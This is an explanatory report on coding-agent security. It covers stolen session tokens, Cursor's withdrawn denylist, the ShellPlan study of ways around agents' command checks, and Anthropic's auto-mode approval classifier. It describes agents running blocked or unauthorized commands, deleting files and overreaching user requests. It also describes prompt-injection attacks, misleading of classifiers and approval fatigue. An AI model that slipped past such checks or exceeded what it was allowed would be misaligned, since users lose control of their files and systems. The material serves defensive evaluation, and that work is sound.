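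Many command-line tools use short-lived tokens. After login, the service issues an access token that expires fairly soon and a refresh token that the program can exchange for a new access token. DBSC works similarly, except that renewal requires a key that nobody can copy. The refresh token is usually just text stored beside the access token, so a thief who copies both can keep renewing access from another computer.

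API keys are often even simpler, with no expiry date unless someone sets one. This makes them convenient for programs that run unattended, but it also lets a thief use a stolen key for longer.

A tool could in principle keep a key in the same security hardware and prove that it has the key each time it renews a token, but the service would have to support this as well. In the meantime, organizations have the cruder option of having a service accept connections only from approved network addresses. The Hacker News notes that this may make a stolen token useless. It works whether the token was stolen from a file or a cookie, because the service does the checking. It suits a company with a fixed office network better than a freelancer who works in cafés, and it fails if the attacker sends requests through the victim's computer.

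The gap matters more for developers than for most people because their tokens can give access to source code. SOCRadar, a company that monitors stolen data, argues that a coding agent's stolen credentials are more dangerous than a single stolen password, since an agent may have access to every repository its user has authorized. It adds that a developer does not have to be an important target to get infected. An infostealer hidden in a pirated game will take a company's source code tokens if they are on the same computer.

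### What signing out everywhere achieves

A service revokes a session by marking it as ended in its own records. The next time anyone sends the cookie, the server finds no valid session and asks for a new login. Every copy of the cookie stops working at once, so the user doesn't need to know who has one. Search Engine Journal quotes Anthropic as saying that signing out "cancels that session everywhere", which is why victims had to log in again on all their devices.

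Signing out blocks a stolen token immediately only if the server checks its records for each request. A service that uses JWTs may instead check the signature and expiry time in the token. That is faster, but a stolen token may keep working until it expires, even after the user signs out. Services can limit this risk with short expiry times or a list of cancelled tokens.

Tokens for command-line tools may also have to be cancelled separately. In *Session hijacked bank account drained*, cyborghound, a user who blames a hijacked session for money lost from a bank account, writes that logging out of all sessions on Claude's website did not cancel tokens that had already been issued. The post refers to an entry in Anthropic's public issue tracker, in which a token reportedly still worked after three or four days. This is one user's account, the cause of the theft is uncertain, and Anthropic may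 have changed the behavior since. Even so, a victim has good reason to look for a separate list of authorized tools and API keys and cancel those too.

Revoking a session cannot undo what the thief has already done with it. Anthropic could refund charges, but it can't take back private conversations the thief has read or a repository the thief has copied. Revocation also affects only one service, while an infostealer takes every session it can find. A victim who hears from Anthropic should therefore assume that email, GitHub and cloud accounts are at risk as well.

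Zorz advises victims to end their sessions at other services after removing the malware, so that it cannot copy the new session cookies. Anthropic had already cancelled the Claude sessions when it sent that advice, but nobody had cancelled the others, so a thief could keep using the victim's email, for example, until the clean-up was finished. Faisal recommends that victims of the OpenCode campaign use a clean device, which avoids this delay because they can end every session before cleaning the infected computer. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* likewise recommends changing passwords from a secure device.

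## Why a list of forbidden commands is not enough: Cursor's denylist

Until July 2025, Cursor users could try to prevent damage by the agent with a denylist of commands it was forbidden to run while working unattended. Cursor then removed the feature and described the removal as a security improvement.

Removing a denylist of dangerous commands can make a product safer, because a denylist checks only the text of a command, and the same text can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. Adding more patterns does not solve this problem, and a user with a long list may feel safe enough to stop watching what the tool does.

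### A forbidden program that started anyway

By default, Cursor's agent asks before it runs a terminal command. Version 0.44 added "Yolo Mode", later renamed auto-run, which let the agent run commands without asking. Users who turned this mode on could add a denylist of forbidden commands, and the agent was supposed to run everything else automatically.

In July 2025, a user called tumeden reported in *Agent Bypasses Denylist* that Cursor's denylist had failed during ordinary work. tumeden's "rather large" denylist included npm, which can start a JavaScript project as well as test it. tumeden had blocked it more out of annoyance than fear of danger, because the agent kept starting a server when tumeden did not want it. The agent ran npm anyway, using a form of the command that the list evidently did not match.

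The report shows no sign of an attacker, or of a model trying to get around the list. A developer might well have typed the same command. Someone replying on Cursor's forum thanked tumeden and passed the report on to the company, but did not explain what had gone wrong.

tumeden was using a version of Cursor from 3 July. Cursor's *Changelog* includes this line among the changes in version 1.3: "Improved security by removing denylist (in favor of allowlists) for auto-run". The date comes from another bug report. positron, in *Executes commands without permission*, complained that the agent had deleted a file without authorization, and gave the build date of version 1.3.0 as 23 July 2025. The reply to positron mentioned that the denylist "is being deprecated", meaning that it was on its way out, and suggested checking the allowlist instead.

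Backslash Security's *Cursor IDE Security Best Practices & Tips* (2025) says that Cursor removed the denylist because Backslash had shown it to be "pretty much useless against simple manipulation". Backslash sells protection for coding tools, so it has an interest in this version of events, and Cursor's changelog mentions neither Backslash nor tumeden.

Cursor has withdrawn the denylist from its editor but not from its separate command-line version. Cursor's *Permissions* still describes deny rules for that version, with `rm` as the usual example. For the editor, Cursor's *Run Modes* lists three modes, none of which has a denylist. In Auto-review, which Cursor has recommended since May 2026, commands on the allowlist run immediately, others run in a sandbox if they can, and a classifier reviews the rest. Allowlist mode doesn't use the classifier. Run Everything runs all commands automatically.

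These settings keep parts of the denylist approach. File-Deletion Protection stops the agent from deleting files automatically, including with `rm`. Users can also describe in plain English the actions they want to review, such as every command that uses AWS, which makes the classifier more likely to block them. Cursor's *Agent Security* calls the run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

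Some users wanted the denylist back. In the forum thread *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, one wanted Cursor to ask permission every time before running `rm` and other risky commands, but to run harmless ones such as `ls`, which lists files, automatically. Another had noticed that the agent could delete a folder without anyone clicking a button, and that the sandbox had not protected the project's own files. The first request is sensible, but nobody can sort commands into risky and harmless ones by their text alone.

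### One command with two effects

Let *c* be the text of a command and *s* the state of the machine when the command runs. The state includes the files on the disk, the values of variables, the installed programs and anything the command can reach over the network. The command's effect depends on both *c* and *s*, so we write it as E(*c*, *s*). *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which the state consists of the project folder, the rest of the file system and the environment variables.

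A denylist is a function D(*c*) that returns either "allow" or "block". The state does not appear in it. Now suppose that some command *c* is harmless in state *s*₁ and ruinous in state *s*₂:

1. E(*c*, *s*₁) is harmless, so D(*c*) should be "allow".
2. E(*c*, *s*₂) is ruinous, so D(*c*) should be "block".
3. D(*c*) has only one value, so it is wrong in at least one of the two states.

This holds no matter how many patterns the list contains or how cleverly they are written. One such command is enough to prove that a perfect denylist is impossible, and such commands are common.

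Take `rm -rf "$TARGET"`, which deletes the folder named by a variable called TARGET. As with a tilde, the shell fills in the path before it starts `rm`. Suppose an agent runs this command twice on Anna's Mac:

| Day | Value of TARGET | What `rm` deletes | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | `/tmp/build-481` | A temporary folder that the agent can create again | Allow |
| Tuesday | `/Users/anna` | Anna's home directory | Block |

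The command's text is identical on both days. A pattern that matches a tilde or the home directory's path allows both deletions, because the command contains neither. A pattern that matches `rm -rf` blocks both. The GPT-5.6 deletions that OpenAI confirmed resembled this example.

An agent's harness could look up the value of TARGET before deciding whether to run the command, and in this example that would be enough. A denylist does not do this, because it checks only the text of the command. In other cases, the harness would also need to know the current folder and whether any folder on the path points somewhere else, as the junctions in Craig's test copy did. The value of TARGET could also change between the check and the deletion.

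The argument leaves open whether a denylist should risk wrongly allowing the command or wrongly blocking it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent runs the command 1,000 times and that TARGET wrongly contains the home directory in two of those runs. Allowing the command would lose two home directories. Blocking it would cause 998 needless interruptions, or 499 for each home directory saved. At ten seconds per interruption, that is about 83 minutes per home directory, which most people would gladly accept. A denylist should therefore block this particular command.

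The calculation is less favorable for a whole list of commands. Most commands that can delete something are much less dangerous than this one, and a developer who has dismissed 998 false alarms may not read the next warning carefully.

### Scripts and web requests

A command that runs a script reveals even less. `./cleanup.sh` runs the file of that name in the current folder. The script might remove old log files at first, but if the agent edits it, the same command might remove the whole project. The command's effect depends on the script's contents, but a denylist pattern can only match its name.

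Forbidding all scripts is hardly practical, because writing and running them is a large part of what coding agents do. Even `npm test` in effect runs a script.

Cursor's classifier partly gets around this problem because it can search the project and open a script before judging the command that would run it. This is an advantage over a denylist, but the classifier can still misunderstand a script it has read, and the fault in Craig's script was easy to miss.

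The information needed to judge whether a web request is safe may not be on the computer at all. A request like the one that deleted the PocketOS database at Railway contains an address, a token and the identifier of a storage volume. Only Railway's records show whether the volume belongs to a test system or to customers, so even a check of every file on the developer's computer would not have revealed this.

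A denylist could forbid the usual program for sending web requests, but agents also use it to download documentation and check whether a server they just started is responding. A harmless request and a destructive one may look the same except for an identifier that means nothing to the reader.

### When the list is too broad

A denylist has to forbid far more than `rm` to block every deletion. A program that moves a file can overwrite another one. A program that mirrors one folder to another deletes files from the copy if they are missing from the original. Git can discard changes that aren't saved elsewhere, and a database program can empty a table.

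Agents routinely delete the results of an old build before starting a new one, replace files, and discard edits that did not work. A denylist broad enough to catch every harmful deletion would interrupt most of this work.

The user who started the thread *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?* thought that Cursor 2.0 had removed the allowlist and that the safe choice was now to approve every command by hand. That would include each run of pytest, a Python testing program that a developer may use dozens of times a day. The user called this a huge step backwards and threatened to cancel the subscription, but also found the alternative of letting the agent run everything without a sandbox "totally unacceptable".

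People in that position may well shorten the list or switch the check off, leaving them less protected than they would have been with a modest list. The TARGET example shows that no list, however narrow or broad its patterns, can stop every harmful command without also stopping some harmless ones.

### Listing what is allowed instead

Computer scientists recognized the weakness of such lists long before coding agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

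They start from the fact that people make mistakes when they write rules. A mistake in a list of permissions usually makes the system refuse something it should have allowed, and the user notices quickly because the work stops. A mistake in a list of exclusions usually makes the system allow something it should have refused, and that may go unnoticed because everything seems to work. tumeden noticed the gap in the denylist because an unwanted server started. If the same gap had let through a deletion in a folder that tumeden rarely opened, tumeden might not have noticed for months.

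In 2005 Marcus Ranum, the inventor of the proxy firewall, called the practice of listing what to block "enumerating badness", in an essay that Schneier on Security's *Marcus Ranum's "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security"* (2005) recommended and SamT (2010) reposted in *Easy Read*. Ranum pointed out that a typical antivirus program knew about more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. It would be far easier to list those 30 and let nothing else run. The list of viruses also needed constant updates, because between 200 and 700 new threats appeared every month.

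Ranum expected executives to object that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list everything legitimate, and answered that a chief technology officer ought to know what the technology is doing. The objection is stronger for coding agents, because nobody can write a complete allowlist for them. Ranum's 30 programs presumably stayed much the same from month to month, but an agent puts together a new command for almost every step, and people use agents partly to avoid working out the commands themselves.

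An allowlist is still the better choice because it does not have to be complete to be safe. If a command is missing from an allowlist, the agent has to ask before running it, whereas a denylist lets the agent run any dangerous command it omits.

Li's measurements support this. Li tested the command checks of eight coding agents under several policies. One was a short allowlist of programs for viewing files and project history. Another combined a broader allowlist with a denylist of ten programs, among them `rm`. The table gives the share of 968 attack commands that each agent's check let through:

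| Coding agent | Short allowlist | Broader allowlist with a denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 87.0% |
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 70.4% |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 36.4% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Codex | 2.1% | 7.2% |

The results for the other two agents, Cline and Continue, were the same under both policies. Cursor was not part of the study, which was limited to agents whose code or command-line programs are open.

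The comparison is somewhat unfair to denylists. Li selected the 968 commands because they broke the read-only rules behind the short allowlist, for example by changing a file, but someone who chooses a denylist may be happy to let the agent change files. In several cases, the results also differed more between agents than between policies. Codex with a denylist let through far fewer attacks than Roo Code with the short allowlist, so the quality of the check matters at least as much as the kind of list.

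### When an allowed program can do many things

An allowlist usually permits a program by name, but many programs do more than their name suggests. Git can display a project's history and also rewrite it. Some programs that developers think of as viewers can write to a file or start another program when run with certain options. A rule that allows such a program for its harmless uses may also allow the harmful ones.

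Li wrote 55 commands using only viewing programs on the allowlist. Each command changed a file or started a program that was not allowed. Of the eight checks tested, Continue's allowed 9 of the commands, Mistral Vibe's allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47.

Mistral Vibe did comparatively well because its makers had added special rules for 15 programs. But these rules mostly forbid particular options, so they are small denylists inside the allowlist, and they missed 20 cases because nobody had thought of them. Codex had a different problem, since a command that matched an allow rule also ran outside the sandbox that would have prevented the changes. Li reported the defects to the vendors on 22 November 2026, so some may soon be fixed.

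Backslash similarly warns that an attacker can use `find`, a program that searches for files, to leak files. Cursor users might put `find` on an allowlist because it seems obviously safe. Backslash recommends using the allowlist and keeping it as short as possible.

Patterns can be narrower than a program's name, but they are then easy to get wrong. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code the rule `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls` with any options but not `lsof`, an unrelated program. Without the space before the asterisk, the rule covers both. A user tired of approval prompts can also save a rule much broader than the task needs.

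Strict allowlists, like broad denylists, also block harmless commands. Li tested the checks on 161 harmless commands that only read files and 316 that did more and should have been stopped under the short allowlist. Codex and Mistral Vibe each let through only 2 of the 316, but stopped 23% and 17% of the harmless commands, respectively. Roo Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code each stopped fewer than 4% of the harmless commands, but let through between 12 and 53 of the 316.

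### Interpreting a command only once

An attacker can also write a forbidden command in a form that an agent's check does not recognize. Li counted 171 public advisories (notices of security flaws) from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways around coding agents' command checks. Of these, 113 concern OpenClaw, and the other 58 are spread over ten agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Amazon Q.

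The count covers reported flaws in every kind of command approval, not just denylists, and it doesn't show how many attackers used those flaws. OpenClaw's large share may partly reflect how many researchers were examining it. Still, 171 advisories in 16 months suggest that vendors will not solve the problem by fixing one gap at a time, an approach Ranum called "penetrate and patch".

Li argues that the flaws have a common cause. The agent analyzes the text of a command to decide whether to allow it. If it does, it passes the original text to the shell, which analyzes it again from the beginning. Whenever the two analyses differ, the shell does something the agent didn't approve. In one case, a fault in a widely used library for analyzing commands hid a second command from the checks of both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI.

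Li's proposed remedy, a program called ShellPlan, analyzes the command once and runs exactly what it has analyzed:

1. ShellPlan turns the text into a structured plan, which lists each program, its arguments and any files it will read from or write to. It understands only part of the shell's language. If a command uses anything else, ShellPlan does not run it and refers it to the user.
2. It compares the plan with the policy. For 20 common programs it has a description of the options and the number of arguments that are acceptable, and it refers anything outside that description to the user.
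3. It replaces variables with their values and checks the result again.
4. It starts each approved program directly. No shell is involved, so nothing analyzes the text a second time.

The descriptions in the second step follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, because they list acceptable options and treat all others as suspect. The third step uses some of the machine's state. If a variable contains a path, ShellPlan checks that path.

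None of the 4,174 attack commands in Li's collections got past ShellPlan. Li also gave ten language models 19 tasks each, of which nine involved an attack and ten were ordinary work, and compared four kinds of check:

| Check | Successful attacks, of 90 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 100 | Typical checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's command lists | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
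| A second language model | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

Roo Code's lists prevented hardly any of the attacks. ShellPlan prevented all of them, but with only 90 attempts, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Li designed both ShellPlan and the attacks, and an outsider might think of other attacks.

ShellPlan's effect on task completion varied widely between models. On standard development tasks, the six most capable models completed 36 out of 36 with ShellPlan, the same as without it. When ShellPlan rejected a command, they usually found another way to write it. The four smaller models were much worse at this and completed only 18 of their 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 33 with no check. Four of the ten ordinary tasks deliberately required shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Nobody could approve rejected commands during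 the test, as a developer normally could.

Recorded sessions are a better guide to everyday use. In 48 sessions of agents repairing real software, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 commands that only read files, or 75%. In 12 sessions with another agent, OpenHands, it accepted none of 108, because OpenHands began every command by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan does not support. Li expects that tracking the current folder would fix this, which is plausible, but for now a developer using ShellPlan with OpenHands would have to approve every command.

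ShellPlan still has the limits that come from the machine's state. It would refer the deletion of TARGET to the user on both Monday and Tuesday, because its descriptions do not cover `rm`. It also cannot guarantee what scripts will do. When Li's policy allowed pytest, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan accepted had effects outside the policy, all because the tests ran the project's own code. Li's study also excludes theft of information. A program with permission to display files might display an SSH key, and ShellPlan's guarantees do not cover that.

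ShellPlan's complexity is another worry, because it has to reproduce much of the shell's behavior. Saltzer and Schroeder advise keeping protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible so that people can inspect every line. Two rounds of auditing found 14 security faults in earlier versions of ShellPlan. A third round found no successful attack on the final version, but it found one unusual arrangement of files in which ShellPlan failed to protect Git's internal data.

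Even so, ShellPlan is a clear improvement on pattern matching, because the check and the shell no longer interpret a command differently. An agent with such a check would probably have handled tumeden's command correctly, since a plan lists the program that is about to start, however the command is written.

### What denylists still do well

A denylist is easy to write and run, and it catches common slips. A single pattern for `rm -rf` with an unquoted tilde would have stopped the command that wiped a Mac in December 2025, and hardly anyone needs to run such a command. An agent that makes a mistake usually writes the command in its normal form, which is the form a denylist is most likely to cover.

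Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction in a footnote. They considered mechanisms that prevent accidents very useful, but of little value as protection if somebody could deliberately bypass them. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* agrees with Ranum that lists of bad things are "fatally flawed" as the main defence, but still accepts them "in helper roles for spot fixes".

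Deny rules work particularly well as narrow exceptions to an allow rule. GitHub shows users of its command-line agent how to allow every Git command except `git push`, which sends changes to a shared repository. Anthropic's documentation has a similar example for Claude Code. The agent can then save its work freely on the developer's own computer, and the developer decides when to share it. If the rule fails once, colleagues receive some unfinished code, which can usually be undone.

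A denylist therefore makes sense where an occasional miss is tolerable. This was true of tumeden's list for npm, because the miss led only to an unwanted server. Someone who puts `rm` on a list to protect the only copy of a project could lose the project to a single miss, and would be safer if the operating system blocked the agent's processes from accessing that copy.

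## Asking the user or asking a second model: Claude Code's approval study

When a list of patterns is not enough to tell whether a command is safe, a coding agent can ask its user or a second model. Claude Code asked the user by default until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews commands instead. Anthropic had published the research behind the change a week earlier. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%.

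The gap is too large to dismiss. But the experiment measured how people click through a series of prompts, which may differ greatly from how well they judge a command they have a reason to examine.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

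A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most prompts are for routine commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a careful reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts a task, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a user may reject a safe plan just to get a different design.

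It does suggest that people object more readily when they can understand what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, but most prompts in real products show only a one-line raw command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. The Railway request that deleted PocketOS's database is an example.

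Many users have set Claude Code to show fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Some of the allow rules are very broad. Anthropic writes that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of all active users wrote a very broad one.

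OpenAI has the same problem with its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sizable minority who let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Automatic approval isn't necessarily a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

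*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run commands without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports had both problems.

### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a preview on 24 March and made it generally available on 10 July. In current versions, it is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order of the checks, which with some exceptions is:

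1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a permission prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, so that they cannot bypass the classifier.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder without further review, apart from some protected files.
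3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks uncertain cases. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. The second stage also let more dangerous actions through.

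The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool requests. It normally doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of the agent's tools. This keeps the agent from influencing the classifier through its explanations and keeps text planted in a web page or file from reaching the classifier.

The disadvantage is that the classifier may know too little. It can evaluate a script that the agent has just written, because the script's text was in a tool request, but not one that was already on the disk. Cursor, by contrast, lets its classifier open such files. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.

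Auto mode gives a user's written instructions more force than they have in Manual mode. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any attempt to send changes to a shared repository. The instruction can be lost if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Permission also has to be specific, so a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

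Some of the default rules would apply to the accidents described earlier. If the conversation the classifier receives does not include the value of the variable in a command like `rm -rf "$TARGET"`, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path. Claude Code has a separate check for attempts to delete the home directory. When it recognizes one in a terminal, it asks the user and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands.

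One weakness from the `npm test` example remains in auto mode. A narrow allow rule for that command still applies, so the command skips the classifier even though the project's files determine what it runs. Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier, but this adds some delay.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A research vendor recruited testers for a coding study in an environment set up for it. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

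Auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the numbers of commands that only one of the two stopped, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With both checks in place, 943 commands would have failed to run. Adding the person raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

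The testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall catch rate, they would have stopped about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start, so the decline in any one person's attention could be smaller.

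If attention does decline like this, a system that asks more often can be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches that conclusion with a model of a reviewer who gets tired, and the testers' figures can illustrate it. Suppose three dangerous commands come up late in a session. One system has asked the user about only a few actions by then, and it asks about two of the three commands. The user has a 17% chance of stopping each of those two, so they stop 0.34 commands on average. Another system has already asked 60 times, and it asks about all three. The user now has a 5% chance of stopping each one, so they stop 0.15 on average.

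### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The testers had no project of their own at stake. Someone working in a disposable environment loses nothing by approving a bad command, so they have less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose folder holds the only copy of a project. It is also unclear how much programming the testers knew. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart in that article that calls them developers.

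On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Developers with something at stake would also have to stop 6.5 times as large a share of dangerous commands as the testers did just to match the classifier.

People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance for $12. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

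Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. The actions were also much milder than a dangerous shell command, and more than a third were unrequested, so the 59.6% and 13.6% are not directly comparable. But the difference suggests that the design of the prompts accounts for some of the testers' poor performance.

Asking users less often may not be enough. In another group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and did worst, mostly because people chose "ask" for nearly every category and then approved what the agent proposed.

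### What the classifier misses

The 89% figure covers clearly dangerous commands. Agents' real mistakes often look like sensible steps toward the user's goal, and these are harder for a classifier to catch. When auto mode launched, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions where an agent went further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

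In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request may not have agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared project.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) concentrated on such cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or the acceptable risk was not, and checked 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because more than a third of all the actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Even among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

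These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% does not estimate how often auto mode fails in normal work. Ji and colleagues also tested the version available in April, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. For one round of changes, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, while Apollo held back others for a second test. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

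The gap for file edits could matter in practice because an agent can often remove an entry from a list of servers by editing a file instead of running a command. Anthropic allows these edits because a developer can review them with version control. That is reasonable as long as the project has a usable history, which Craig's project no longer had after the deletion.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

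Serious harm (rated 7 or higher) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap between the two at every severity level it tested.

Flagged sessions are not a random sample, however, so the comparison depends on how often each mode leads to a flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode is worse if its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, but Anthropic does not say how often each mode is flagged.

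Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. A developer about to change a production database might well have stayed in Manual mode, as Anthropic advised, which would put more of the dangerous work in that group. But if people left auto mode running on longer tasks, each session gave the agent more chances to do damage, and the lower rate would understate auto mode's advantage.

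These figures are therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment, in which the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. They still make it less likely that auto mode was causing a lot of unnoticed damage.

### Tests with planted instructions

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure how often prompt injection succeeded against Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that could cause irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

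| Agent | Successful attacks with checks bypassed | Successful attacks with a model reviewing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result provides little evidence about the classifier. An average success rate of 0.09% is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 for each of the three models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent because the models themselves resisted the attacks. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, had more attacks to stop and reduced the number of successes from about 137 to 42.

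The comparison between the companies seems reasonably fair, though Anthropic paid for it. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against Claude than against GPT-5.6. But it replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, which lacked any protections built into the originals. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

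The result of zero successes in 720 attempts is also less conclusive than it sounds, because the attempts were ten runs each of only 72 scenarios. Auto mode could still fail against up to about 4% of new scenarios. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. He also doubted that any version could stop an attack in which a malicious third-party package told the agent to download a second package that stole data.

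Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's count, worked 80% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues found during testing that attackers could sometimes mislead Auto-review, OpenAI's own system, and they do not expect this type of check to provide guarantees.

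### Changes a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Human review added only 0.6 percentage points in the experiment, but the testers were clicking through prompts in an unfamiliar environment. The person responsible for a database may know things the classifier isn't given, such as which copy customers use and whether a backup exists elsewhere.

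The classifier's misses also matter more when a mistake would do more damage. If an agent attempted 20 clearly dangerous commands on a company's live systems, a classifier that catches 89% would be expected to let about two through. That may be acceptable when only a temporary folder is at risk, but it usually isn't for a customer database.

A user can keep auto mode on and still require a prompt for a few commands by writing ask rules for them. Anthropic's example is a rule that triggers a prompt before every `git push`. These rules have the same weakness as other pattern-based rules, but they keep prompts few enough that a person might read them.

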